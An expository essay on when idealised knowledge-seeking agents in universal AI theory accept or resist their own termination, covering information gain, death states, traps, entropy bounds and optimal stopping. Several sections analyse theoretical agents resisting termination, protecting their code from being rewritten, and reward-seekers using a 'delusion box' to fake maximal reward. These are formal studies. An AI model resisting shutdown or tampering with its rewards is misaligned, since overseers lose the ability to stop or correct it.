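# When a knowledge-seeking agent would accept its own termination

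## What is a knowledge-seeking agent, and what does termination mean for it?

A knowledge-seeking agent is an idealised decision-maker whose only goal is to learn about its environment. It starts with a set of hypotheses about how the world works and chooses the actions it expects to teach it most about which one is true. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau proposed such agents in 2011. They belong to universal artificial intelligence, a theory in which researchers study agents with unlimited computing power to work out what ideal learning and choice would look like. The best-known agent in that theory is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which maximises reward and can learn any computable environment.

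No computer can run either agent in full. But both are defined exactly, so questions about them can have exact answers, including whether such an agent would accept its own termination. The agent values running only for what it will learn. Termination ends its learning, which gives it a reason to keep running, but that reason is weak when it would learn very little by continuing. The answer depends heavily on what "learn" and "stop" mean.

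### The loop and the agent's beliefs

At each step, the agent sends an action and the environment returns a percept. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that assigns a next action to every possible history, and an environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next percept, given the history and the latest action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a percept consists of an observation and a numerical reward. A knowledge-seeking agent receives the same percepts but attaches no value to the reward.

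In this set-up, the agent is separate from its environment. Aslanides (2016), in the thesis *AIXIJS*, calls this dualistic, meaning that the environment supplies percepts but plays no part in the agent's reasoning. A real machine, however, would be part of the world it studies.

Suppose, as a small example, that a machine holds a bent coin. The agent has two actions, flip and wait. Flipping returns heads or tails, and waiting returns a blank. The agent considers two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and that it lands heads with probability 0.1. These two make up its hypothesis class. Its prior, the weight it gives each hypothesis before acting, is 1/2 for each. (None of the papers discussed here uses this coin. Its numbers come from applying their definitions.)

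To predict the next percept, the agent averages over its hypotheses. The result is the mixture, written ξ:

ξ(e) = Σ_ν w(ν) · ν(e)

Here e is a percept, ν (the Greek letter nu) is a hypothesis, w(ν) is the hypothesis's current weight, and ν(e) is the probability of e under ν. The mixture probability of heads on the first flip is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5. So the agent predicts the first flip as it would for a fair coin, even though it is certain the coin is not fair.

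When the percept arrives, the agent updates by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each hypothesis's weight by ν(e)/ξ(e), the probability that the hypothesis gave the percept divided by the probability that the mixture gave it. If the first flip lands heads, the weight on the 0.9 hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.9, and the other falls to 0.1. If a hypothesis gave the percept zero probability, its weight drops to zero and stays there. Because a zero weight can never increase, the theory requires a prior that gives every hypothesis in the class some weight. It also assumes that the true environment is in the class.

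The coin's two hypotheses came ready-made. A fully general agent has no such help, and its class is enormous: roughly, every environment that a computer program could simulate, random ones included. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give such an agent the universal prior,

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment whose description needs ten more bits than another's starts with about a thousandth of its weight. Simple worlds get a long head start, but the prior excludes no complicated ones. The lengths depend somewhat on the choice of programming language, and no program can compute K in general, which is one of the reasons why the full agent exists only on paper.

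### Why Orseau dropped the reward

AIXI has the same loop, mixture and prior as a knowledge-seeking agent. According to *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), the knowledge-seeking agents differ in implementation from the Bayesian reward-maximiser only in their utility functions. Orseau had two reasons for changing the utility function.

One reason concerned autonomy. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) argued that AIXI depends on a "teacher" who sets its tasks by defining its rewards. The journal version (Orseau, 2014) adds that this arguably makes AIXI an incomplete definition of a generally intelligent agent. The other reason was that AIXI can settle into poor behaviour. A reward-seeker must keep choosing between collecting the rewards it knows about and looking for better ones, and AIXI sometimes stops looking too early. An agent whose goal is to explore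 doesn't face that choice.

Orseau later also argued, in an interview published as *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), that an agent can fake rewards by tampering with its surroundings but cannot fake knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would plant there. Ring and Orseau had made a version of this argument in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, using a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. A reward-seeking agent uses the box to set its reward permanently to the maximum. An agent that aims to predict its inputs correctly uses it to feed itself a trivially predictable sequence. A knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, since it would cut the agent off from the part of the world it has yet to learn. Ring and Orseau offered these as informal arguments, with proofs only where they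 could find them.

The comparison with the predictor matters for termination because a knowledge-seeking agent values the process of learning, and a dead end offers nothing to learn. An agent stuck in a place where every observation is the same predicts perfectly, so a dead end would be ideal if "seeking knowledge" meant trying to reach a state where one can predict everything. In Muehlhauser's interview, Orseau called this a misreading and said that the knowledge-seeking agent gives no value to jumping into such a trap.

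### From surprise to information gain

The 2011 agent measured learning by surprise, so it preferred percepts to which its mixture gave a low probability. This works well if every hypothesis is deterministic, because each hypothesis then gives a percept a probability of either 1 or 0. Any uncertainty in the mixture comes only from the agent not yet knowing which hypothesis is true, so a surprising percept always eliminates at least one hypothesis.

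When the world contains chance, an outcome can be surprising without teaching the agent much. Suppose the agent has flipped the bent coin a thousand times and is practically certain that it lands heads nine times in ten. The next flip will teach it almost nothing, but the outcome is still uncertain by about 0.47 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. An agent that maximises surprise would therefore keep flipping. Orseau's example was a detuned television, which the 2011 agent might watch forever. Aslanides reproduced the failure in a simulated grid that contained a source of random observations. Two surprise-seeking agents got stuck on the noise and stopped exploring, while a successor built to ignore noise kept exploring normally.

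That successor came from Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*. They replaced the improbability of what the agent sees with the change that seeing it makes to the agent's beliefs. The earlier kind is now usually called the entropy-seeking agent and the later kind the information-seeking agent, or KL-KSA. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, states the two value functions side by side. Let e stand for the whole string of percepts from now until the horizon, which is how far ahead the agent counts what it will learn, and let all probabilities be those that hold given the history and the actions that policy π would take. For the entropy-seeking agent the value of π is

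V_H(π) = Σ_e ξ(e) · log₂(1/ξ(e))

which is the average surprise that the agent expects, with the agent itself as judge of what is surprising. For the information-seeking agent it is

V_I(π) = Σ_ν w(ν) · Σ_e ν(e) · log₂(ν(e)/ξ(e))

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares the predictions of a single hypothesis with those of the mixture. The outer sum averages this divergence over the hypotheses by their current weight. So V_I is high when the policy leads to situations where the hypotheses that still have weight make different predictions, and zero when they all make the same predictions, even if the observations they predict are very noisy.

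Aslanides shows that an agent maximising expected disagreement between hypotheses is also maximising how much it expects to learn. Learning here means a fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs, which is its uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. The expected fall is the uncertainty before each possible percept e minus the uncertainty after it, weighted by ξ(e) and summed over percepts. By Bayes' rule, each hypothesis's new weight is its old weight times ν(e)/ξ(e). Substituting this into the sum cancels the factor ξ(e) and leaves the double sum above.

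In the coin example, both ways of calculating information gain give the same answer. The agent starts with two equally likely hypotheses, which is exactly 1 bit of uncertainty. After one flip, whichever way it lands, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the agent gains about 0.53 bits. The second method compares each hypothesis's predictions with the mixture's. Each hypothesis gives one outcome probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, while the mixture gives both 0.5, so the divergence is 0.9 × log₂(1.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.2) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53. The entropy-seeking agent would value the same flip at a full bit, because it also counts the 0.47 bits of pure randomness. The information-seeking agent can never expect to gain more from the coin than its initial 1 bit of uncertainty, a limit that matters later. If every hypothesis is deterministic, there is no randomness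 to count, and the two value functions coincide, as Leike notes.

Leike and Aslanides both define information gain as the drop in uncertainty, which can be negative for a single observation. Suppose the first flip lands heads and the second lands tails. The second flip takes the weights from 0.9 and 0.1 back to even, so the agent's uncertainty rises by 0.53 bits, even though it has learned that its confidence was premature. The alternative is to measure how far the observation moved the agent's beliefs, as the divergence of the posterior (the updated weights) from the prior. This is never negative, and for the second flip it is about 0.74 bits. The two measures are equal when averaged over what the agent expects to see, so they lead to the same actions. From here on, "information gain" means the second measure.

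### Missing percepts and death states

Termination means that the agent receives no further percepts and takes no further actions. The agent can foresee this even though the loop places it outside the environment. In Muehlhauser's interview, Orseau gave the example of an anvil falling on the agent's body. If the sensors and limbs count as part of the environment, the agent can predict that the anvil will destroy them and that it will receive no percepts afterwards. Within this framework, however, it cannot represent damage to its own reasoning, such as damage caused by a drug or an edit to its source code.

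*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives two mathematical definitions of termination, which it calls death.

In one of them the percept simply fails to come. A policy is a rule for acting on histories that end in a percept, so if the environment returns none, the agent has nothing to act on and the loop halts. To express the chance of this, let the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to less than 1. Suppose that the coin machine has a 1 per cent chance of breaking at each flip, after which it returns nothing. The mixture for the first flip is then 0.495 for heads and 0.495 for tails. The sum is 0.99, and the missing 0.01 is the chance of termination. In general the shortfall is

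L = 1 − Σ_e ξ(e)

Mathematicians call a probability assignment with such gaps a semimeasure, and L is the semimeasure loss. AIXI already had these gaps because it takes every program as a hypothesis, and some programs print a few percepts and then compute forever without printing another. Because of the halting problem, no general procedure can exclude all such programs. Martin and colleagues proposed interpreting the loss as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. Some semimeasure can represent any given sequence of termination probabilities.

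Other authors treat the gaps as a defect and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. Leike and Hutter do this when they define knowledge-seeking agents, and they illustrate a good reason for it with two hypotheses and two actions. Action α returns a percept with probability only 0.1, but that percept would settle which hypothesis is true. Action β returns a percept with probability 0.5, but the percept is the same under both hypotheses. Otherwise the environment ends. Without rescaling, an entropy-seeking agent that looks one step ahead scores α at 0.43 bits and β at 0.5 bits, so it picks β and learns nothing. β's score comes entirely from the surprise of receiving a percept at all. The formula for V_I, applied to the same unscaled numbers, gives 0.1 for α and 0 for β, so the information-seeking agent chooses α even though it is more likely to lead to termination. But an agent whose predictions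 always add up to 1 never expects a missing percept, so anyone who rescales has to represent termination in some other way.

The alternative is a death state, in which the agent still receives percepts and sends actions, but the same percept repeats forever whatever it does. Martin and colleagues show how to turn any environment with missing percepts into one with a death state. They add a new percept, which in the coin machine might be a dark screen, and give it the missing probability, here 0.01. They then stipulate that once this percept appears, it repeats with certainty. The probabilities now add up to 1, and the chance of entering the death state equals the old chance that no percept would come.

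They prove that the two models are interchangeable for a reward-maximiser as long as the death state carries a reward of zero, since every policy then has the same value in both. The missing-percept model gives termination a value of zero without anyone choosing that number, because a sum over percepts that never arrive is zero. In the death-state model, someone has to choose the reward, and the agent's behaviour can depend heavily on that choice. The models also differ in a way that doesn't affect reward but might affect knowledge. The death state's dark screen is a percept, so the agent could in principle learn something from the moment it appears, whereas it can't learn from a percept that never arrives.

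### Accept, prefer, resist

The agent's attitude to termination depends only on how the value of continuing compares with the value of stopping. The value of continuing is the most that the agent can expect to gain, by its own measure, if the interaction goes on. The value of stopping is the score that its utility function assigns to having ended.

If continuing is worth more than stopping, the agent resists termination, which means that it will sacrifice information it could have gathered elsewhere to prevent it. For example, if the agent has not yet flipped the coin, stopping scores zero, and the agent will be terminated at once unless it acts, it will sacrifice up to 0.53 bits for an action that allows only one flip. If stopping is worth more, the agent prefers termination and will sacrifice information to bring it about. If the two are worth the same, the agent accepts termination and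 will sacrifice nothing to prevent it. This is the case when stopping scores zero and the agent knows the coin's bias for certain, with nothing else in its world to discover.

Accepting termination means only that the agent values stopping and continuing equally, and the theory doesn't constrain what an agent does in a tie. Leike remarks that any way of breaking a tie is as good as another, and the agents that Ring and Orseau describe take whichever tied action comes first alphabetically. An agent that accepts termination might therefore seek it or avoid it for no reason. If stopping is scored at zero, even a thousandth of a bit left to learn is enough to make the agent resist, though only in ways that take very little effort.

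## Why does wanting knowledge normally give an agent a reason to keep running?

An information-seeking agent gains no information after termination. While it runs, it expects to gain some or, at worst, none. So if termination scores zero and running carries no penalty, the agent will either resist termination or accept it, but will never prefer it to running.

### Why the expected gain is never negative

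It isn't obvious that the agent can't expect to lose by observing, because a single observation can leave it less certain than before. The proof starts from V_I, which averages over hypotheses. Bayes' rule turns the same quantity into an average over percepts:

V_I(π) = Σ_e ξ(e) · D(e), where D(e) = Σ_ν w(ν|e) · log₂(w(ν|e)/w(ν))

Here w(ν|e) is the weight of hypothesis ν once the agent has seen e. D(e) is therefore the information gain from e.

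For every positive x, ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = w(ν)/w(ν|e) and averaging both sides over the hypotheses with their posterior weights gives −D(e) on the left, up to a positive constant for the change of logarithm. The posterior weights cancel on the right, leaving a sum of prior weights minus 1, which is at most zero. So D(e) is at least zero, and it equals zero only if the percept leaves every weight unchanged. V_I is a sum of these gains, each multiplied by a probability, so it can't be negative either. This holds even if the probabilities add up to less than 1, because a missing percept only removes a term from the sum.

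After the bent coin has landed heads once, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, which leaves the agent with 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The agent expects a second head with probability 0.82, and that would cut its uncertainty to about 0.1 bits. It expects tails with probability 0.18, and that would raise its uncertainty to 1 bit. On average the uncertainty falls to 0.26 bits, so the second flip is worth 0.21 bits to the agent, even though it might end up less sure.

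V_I is a mutual information, the average number of bits that learning one unknown thing reveals about another. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) writes the information-seeking agent's value function as the mutual information between the agent's future sensor values and the parameters that define its environment. The idea of choosing observations by how much they are expected to reveal predates the agent, and *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) credits it to Dennis Lindley's work in 1956 and David MacKay's in 1992.

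Mutual information also adds up over time. The agent expects to learn 0.53 bits from the first flip and, after seeing it, another 0.21 bits from the second, for a total of 0.74 bits. Since the expected gain from a later observation can't be negative, extending a run never lowers its expected total.

An agent gains no more information after it stops. If it receives no more percepts, there is no information gain to add to its total. If it instead enters a death state, every hypothesis makes the same prediction, so later percepts can't change the weights it assigns to those hypotheses.

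### When the agent accepts termination

The value of continuing is the highest V_I of any available policy. It is zero only if no available policy could produce a percept that changes the hypotheses' weights. So the agent is indifferent to termination exactly when, under every available policy, all hypotheses that still have weight assign the same probability to any given string of percepts up to the horizon.

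An agent can meet this condition without knowing its environment, if it has no way to learn more. Suppose the coin machine's lever jams permanently before the first flip, so the agent can only wait. Both hypotheses now predict that it will see nothing but blanks. The agent still has a full bit of uncertainty about the coin, but it would not sacrifice anything to keep running. If it thought there was a 1 per cent chance of the lever coming free in time for one flip, its expected information gain from continuing would be 0.01 × 0.53, or about 0.005 bits, and it would weakly resist termination.

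The entropy-seeking agent can't prefer termination in this model either, provided its probabilities add up to 1, because the surprise of a percept is never negative. But it is much harder to satisfy, because its value of continuing reaches zero only when it can predict every percept with certainty. Even once it knows the coin's bias, it resists termination because each flip is still random.

### What the argument assumes

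An agent could come to prefer termination if any of these assumptions failed:

- Stopping scores zero. A utility function could score stopping above zero, or score running below it, as Ring and Orseau do by giving their knowledge-seeker a negative scale.
- Running costs nothing. After three heads in a row, the agent has only 0.015 bits left to learn about the coin. If each further step cost it 0.02 bits, it would do better to stop.
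- The agent counts its total gain. The average gain per flip is 0.53 bits after one flip and 0.37 bits after two, so an agent that maximised the average would want to stop after the first.
- The agent keeps what it has learned. Bayesian updating in this framework never forgets, but a machine that expected its memory to decay might have something to lose by running on.
- The ending itself teaches nothing.
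- Learning is the agent's only goal. An agent that also cared about which percepts it received might pay to avoid unpleasant ones.

The proof also requires the agent to measure all its probabilities on the same scale, and one published definition doesn't do this. Leike and Hutter rescale the mixture so that its probabilities add up to 1, but not the individual hypotheses. If the environment might end, the hypotheses can give every percept a lower probability than the mixture does, which makes the logarithm negative.

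Leike and Hutter's two-action example shows the effect. Putting its numbers into their definition gives −0.23 bits for the informative action α and −0.5 bits for the uninformative β, though they don't give these values themselves. If stopping scores zero, an agent following the formula exactly would rather stop than take either action. This preference looks like an accident of notation rather than a fact about knowledge-seeking, since it disappears if one rescales both the hypotheses and the mixture, or neither.

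### Traps

A trap is a situation that the agent can enter but never leave, and a death state is an extreme case. Orseau and colleagues report that the information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead to traps. They define the agent for any countable class of stochastic environments and any prior, so the definition doesn't depend on the universal prior.

The value function explains why the agent would avoid a barren trap even if it had no fear of traps. If the agent learns nothing from entering the trap or staying in it, that plan is worth zero, so the agent prefers any alternative that offers even a little to learn.

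This reasoning fails when entering the trap is itself informative. Suppose the agent can pry open the coin machine, which displays the coin's true bias for one step and then leaves the screen dark forever. Before the first flip, prying it open is worth 1 bit. An agent that counts only the next step values flipping at 0.53 bits, so it chooses the trap. If the machine also holds a second coin of unknown bias, an agent with plenty of time will study that coin first, because it couldn't do so after opening the machine.

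Therefore, no theorem can show that this agent avoids every inescapable trap. It avoids traps in which it would learn less, from the moment it enters, than it could by staying out. But it can avoid a trap only if it gives enough weight to hypotheses that predict one.

### When the environment can rewrite the agent

So far the environment has had no access to the agent's reasoning. Ring and Orseau store the agent's program inside an environment that can read and overwrite it, and an infinitely fast device outside the environment runs whatever program is stored there. At each step the agent sends an action, a program for the delusion box (the device that lets it rewrite its own observations) and a description of the program it wants to run next. It receives an observation and the program that will run next, which may differ from the one it described.

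An agent in this set-up is mortal because a change to its code can stop it from pursuing its original utility function. This isn't quite termination in the sense used so far, because percepts keep arriving and some program keeps choosing actions, though that program may no longer be the agent's own.

Ring and Orseau compare four kinds of agent, which seek reward, a fixed goal, correct predictions or knowledge, with a survival agent, which scores 1 for each step on which its code is intact and 0 for every other step. The survival agent explores only as far as this helps it stay intact, and in some environments it stops exploring altogether. In one environment Ring and Orseau describe, one action is harmless and the other deletes the agent's program for a single step before restoring it. Once the survival agent thinks this environment is likely enough, it never tries the second action again,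 so it would never find out if that action later became harmless.

The reward-seeker ends up behaving much the same way. Once it has used the box to fix its reward at the maximum, the only threat left is losing the code that operates the box. Ring and Orseau show this exactly for a special case in which the only other program that could run is a "simpleton" that sets the box to output zero. The optimal reward-seeker, which already knows its environment, then receives the maximum reward exactly when its code is intact. Its reward therefore matches the survival agent's utility function, and because the two agents also look equally far ahead, they behave identically. Ring and Orseau think it is reasonable to expect similar behaviour from a reward-seeker that is still learning, but they don't prove it.

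In a similar special case, the prediction-seeker also comes to resemble the survival agent, but it faces a dilemma. It can't see the world while the box is feeding it a predictable sequence, yet it needs to observe the world to stay safe, and doing so leads to prediction errors. The goal-seeker's behaviour depends on its goal. It might first secure a safe place, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box to make its goal appear achieved. Or it might try to actually achieve the goal.

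The knowledge-seeker also has a reason to guard its code, because learning requires it to choose its actions intelligently. Ring and Orseau expect the threat of death to make it "somewhat more timorous". But in Statement 7 they claim that the optimal knowledge-seeker, unlike the optimal reward-seeker, does not reduce to a survival agent.

### Does the argument for Statement 7 work?

Their argument uses a stand-in for the knowledge-seeker, a surprise-seeking agent that scores 1 whenever its input differs from what it predicted. To match the survival agent, the stand-in would have to score 1 exactly when its code is intact. Ring and Orseau assume that an agent whose code has changed receives only a predictable input of 0. Surprise then implies intact code. But intact code doesn't guarantee surprise, since an intelligent agent may find itself somewhere dull. So the two utility functions differ.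 (The paper prints the two implication arrows the wrong way round, though the reasons it gives in words are clear.)

This is suggestive but not a proof. The stand-in gets a point for each surprise, whereas their knowledge-seeker's utility depends on how improbable its whole history is at one distant step. More seriously, agents with different utility functions can behave identically. If staying intact were always the best way to get surprises, the surprise-seeker would do whatever the survival agent does. Telling them apart requires a situation in which they choose differently.

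For the information-seeking agent, such situations are easy to find. In the example with actions α and β, a survival agent takes β, which gives it a 0.5 chance of continuing instead of 0.1. The information-seeking agent takes α, because it would learn nothing from β. A survival agent would also never pry open the coin machine. Once the coin's bias is known and nothing else is left to discover, the survival agent still gives something up to keep running, while the information-seeking agent gives up nothing. Statement 7 therefore seems right, and these cases support it better than the original argument does.

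The argument also depends more than it appears to on the assumption that a rewritten agent sees only zeros. In Ring and Orseau's equations, the original agent scores the whole future by its own utility function, including the part in which another program chooses the actions. Being replaced is therefore a loss only if the replacement would learn less. Suppose the environment is about to overwrite the agent at the coin machine. The agent loses everything it could have learned about the coin if the new program only ever waits, but it loses nothing and has no reason to object if the new program flips at every step. This follows from the value function, though the paper doesn't mention it. The survival agent, by contrast, scores zero for any change to its code, however well the new program explores.

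### What survival is worth

A knowledge-seeking agent values survival only for what it expects to learn by surviving. To remove a threat of termination that has probability p, it will give up at most p times the value it places on continuing. Before the first flip, with unlimited flips ahead, the agent expects to learn 1 bit from the coin, so removing a 1 per cent threat of termination is worth 0.01 bits. After three heads in a row, only 0.015 bits remain to be learned, and removing the same threat is worth 0.00015 bits.

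A survival agent values continuing equally however much it already knows, because it looks a fixed number of steps ahead and values each step it remains intact at 1. Agents with persistence built in as a prior belief likewise have a reason to continue that doesn't depend on having something left to learn. A knowledge-seeker might still protect itself for a very long time, but only if there continues to be something for it to learn.

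## Does a knowledge-seeker run out of things to learn?

The 1-bit limit on what the agent can expect to learn from the coin is an example of a general bound. Over its whole future, an agent can expect to learn at most the entropy of its prior, which is its initial uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. If that entropy is finite, the amount it expects to learn per step must shrink toward zero. But the universal prior, which the theory uses for a fully general agent, has infinite entropy.

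### The entropy bound

*Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) proves the bound for a predictor that observes a sequence without acting on it. The proof also works for an agent because, once the policy is fixed, each hypothesis assigns a probability to every string of percepts.

Suppose that a particular hypothesis ν is true, and let x be the string of percepts up to some step. The mixture is a sum that includes ν with weight w(ν), and none of its other terms is negative, so

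ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) · ν(x)

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

log₂(ν(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ log₂(1/w(ν))

The left side, averaged over the strings that ν would produce, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the hypothesis and the mixture. This divergence is a sum over steps, because ν(x)/ξ(x) is a product with one factor for each percept, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The right side doesn't depend on the length of the string. So if ν is true, the divergences between its predictions and the mixture's add up to at most log₂(1/w(ν)) bits, even over an infinite run. Lattimore and colleagues credit this result to Ray Solomonoff, whose theory of prediction is the source of the universal prior.

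V_I is the average of these divergences over the hypotheses, weighted by the prior. Putting the limit for each hypothesis into that average gives

V_I(π) ≤ Σ_ν w(ν) · log₂(1/w(ν)) = Ent(w)

where Ent(w) is the entropy of the prior. The bound holds for every policy and every horizon. For the bent coin, each hypothesis has weight 1/2 and contributes ½ × 1 bit, for a total of 1 bit.

### The bound in the true environment

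This bound limits what the agent expects, and the agent's expectation is an average over every environment it considers possible. Only one of them is real. Let μ (the Greek letter mu) be the true environment. Just before each percept, the agent can work out how much it expects to learn from it. Let C be the sum of these anticipated gains over the whole run. By the agent's own beliefs, the average of C is at most Ent(w). In the true environment the average can be higher, but not without limit. Since ξ(x) is at least w(μ) · μ(x), no string of percepts is more than 1/w(μ) times as likely in reality as the agent thought. Therefore

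average of C under μ ≤ Ent(w)/w(μ)

For the coin the limit is 2 bits. (The actual figure is 1 bit, because the two hypotheses are mirror images.)

The difference between the two averages can be large. Suppose an agent is watching a lamp that will eventually go out for good. It has 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, under which the lamp stays lit for 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 999 steps, so the entropy of its prior is about 10 bits. The lamp will actually stay lit for 999 steps. At each step the agent expects to learn something, mainly because the lamp might go out and reveal which hypothesis is true, but it learns only that one more hypothesis is false. Its actual gains add up to about 10 bits, while the gains it anticipated add up to about 43.

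The lamp is a version of an example that Lattimore and colleagues describe in ones and zeros. They also give a tighter bound for N equally likely hypotheses. The average of C under the truth is then at most 6(ln N)² + 14 ln N + 8 in natural units of about 1.44 bits each. For N = 1,000 this is about 560 bits, compared with about 10,000 under the general bound. The example shows that no bound for this case could grow more slowly than (ln N)².

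If the entropy is finite, the sum of the agent's anticipated gains is finite with probability 1, so the gain it anticipates from its next percept must shrink towards zero.

### The universal prior has infinite entropy

None of this helps with the universal prior, because its Ent(w) is infinite. *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability* (Tadaki, 2008) proves this for weights over finite binary strings, where each string s has a weight of about 2^(−K(s)) and K(s) is the length of the shortest program that prints s.

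The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the sum of K(s) · 2^(−K(s)) over all strings were a finite number d. Dividing every term by d would give weights r(s) that add up to 1. A program could approximate these weights from below, and a universal prior bounds any such weights up to a constant factor c, so r(s) ≤ c · 2^(−K(s)) for every string. Cancelling 2^(−K(s)) from both sides leaves K(s) ≤ c · d, so no string would need a program longer than c · d bits. But there are infinitely many strings and only finitely many programs up to any given length, so the sum must be infinite.

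Tadaki's theorem is about strings, but it extends to environments. For every string there is an environment that displays the string, whatever the agent does, and then displays blanks forever. The environment's description is at most a fixed number of bits longer than the string's, so these environments alone make the entropy infinite.

An infinite upper limit on learning means that learning need not end, but it doesn't prove that learning will continue. An agent with a jammed lever learns nothing, whatever its prior. Under the universal prior, however, an agent with an unlimited horizon and no discounting has an infinite expected total gain, because it can tell display environments apart just by watching. This gain stays infinite after any finite history, because Tadaki's theorem also covers the set of all strings with a given prefix. Such an agent would always resist termination, even if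 it expected to learn almost nothing from the next percept.

It would also be unable to choose between plans, since a good plan and a poor one could both have infinite value. There are two ways round this. Leike and Hutter keep the universal prior but give the agent a finite lifetime. With a finite set of possible percepts, each step can yield only a limited number of bits, and so can any fixed number of steps. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, change the prior instead, making each weight proportional to

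2^(−K(ν)(1+ε))

for some small positive number ε. They cite Orseau and colleagues for the proof that the entropy is then finite. A short argument shows why. Apart from constants, each term in the entropy is K · 2^(−εK) times 2^(−K). The first factor is never more than about 0.53/ε, and the second adds up to at most 1 over all environments.

The entropy is finite for every positive ε, but it grows without limit as ε approaches zero. The theory doesn't specify a value for ε, so how much the agent expects to learn over its lifetime depends partly on a technical choice. The bound on C in the true environment is also finite now, but barely informative. If the shortest description of the true environment takes 100 bits, its starting weight is roughly 2^(−100), so the bound is on the order of 10^30 times the entropy.

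### Nearly exhausted is not exhausted

Even with a small, finite entropy, the value of continuing can approach zero without reaching it. In the coin example, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.9 hypothesis by 9 and each tail divides them by 9, so the odds depend only on the number of heads minus the number of tails. If heads lead by two, the odds are 81 to 1.

| Lead of heads | Uncertainty left (bits) | Expected gain from the next flip (bits) |
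|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.095 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.0035 |
| 4 | 0.0022 | 0.0004 |

With a lead of two and unlimited flips ahead, the agent would sacrifice up to 0.095 bits to prevent termination, or up to 0.03 bits if it could flip only once more. After 20 flips with 18 heads, a typical run for this coin, about 3 × 10^(−14) bits remain. The amount stays above zero because both hypotheses allow both outcomes, so no finite run of flips can eliminate either one. If running carries no penalty, the agent will therefore always have some reason to resist termination.

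Suppose instead that the coin has either two heads or two tails. One flip settles which, leaving the agent nothing else to discover, so it accepts termination from then on. The agent can run out of things to learn in finite time here because the flip contradicts one hypothesis outright, whereas noisy evidence would only make a hypothesis less likely.

### When each step has a cost

A small cost changes this. Suppose that each flip costs the agent c bits. It then cares about something besides learning, so it is no longer a pure knowledge-seeker, but the change gives its learning a definite end. After every flip it faces what mathematicians call an optimal stopping problem. If stopping scores zero, the value of having the option to flip is

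U(k) = max{0, g(k) − c + average of U(next lead)}

Here k is the current lead, g(k) is the expected gain from the next flip, and the average is over the coin's two possible outcomes.

With c = 0.02, the agent stops flipping at a lead of three, because the 0.015 bits left to learn are less than c, so U(3) = 0. At a lead of two, the next flip is worth 0.030 bits, which is more than c, so the agent flips. Solving the equation gives U(2) ≈ 0.054 and U(0) ≈ 0.91. The agent flips until either side leads by three, which it expects to take 3.7 flips. Until then it resists termination, though at a lead of two it will give up at most 0.054 bits to prevent it, compared with 0.095 if c were 0.

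At a lead of three, the agent's attitude to termination depends on which steps are penalized. If waiting carries no penalty, the agent can stop flipping and wait, so it accepts termination. If every step, including waiting, carries a penalty of 0.02 bits, running is worse than having stopped, so the agent prefers termination.

The agent should consider the value of later flips as well as the next one. With a penalty of c = 0.005 bits per flip and a lead of three, it should flip again even though the next flip alone is worth only 0.0035 bits. A tail would cut the lead to two, where further flips are well worth the penalty, and that possibility raises the value of continuing to about 0.007 bits after penalties. The agent stops only at a lead of four, where the total left to learn is less than the penalty for one flip.

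The classical problem of this kind comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who developed his sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s. An inspector has to decide between two hypotheses, such as whether a batch of goods is good or bad, without taking more samples than necessary. After each sample, the inspector updates the ratio between the probabilities of all the data so far under the two hypotheses, and stops once the ratio crosses one of two fixed boundaries. The agent at the coin machine follows the same kind of rule when c = 0.02, with boundaries at 729 to 1 in either direction. The inspector wants to avoid a wrong verdict and the agent wants bits, but both stop when further evidence is no longer worth gathering.

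The entropy bound also limits the agent's expected running time. An agent that can stop at any time won't choose a plan if c times the expected number of steps exceeds the expected gain, which is at most Ent(w). It therefore expects to run for at most Ent(w)/c steps. For the coin with c = 0.02, this limit is 50 flips, far more than the 3.7 the agent actually expects, but the argument works for any class of environments with a finite-entropy prior. If the entropy is infinite, the argument gives no limit.

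### Agents whose exploration dies out

Some reward-seeking agents use the same idea and explore only when there is enough to learn. Leike and Hutter describe one such agent, Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, which compares the highest available information-seeking value with a threshold. If the value is higher, the agent explores for a while. Otherwise it takes one step towards reward and checks again. The threshold acts much like a penalty for exploring. In this version it falls slowly towards zero, so the agent may keep returning to exploration forever, but the fraction of its time spent exploring approaches zero.

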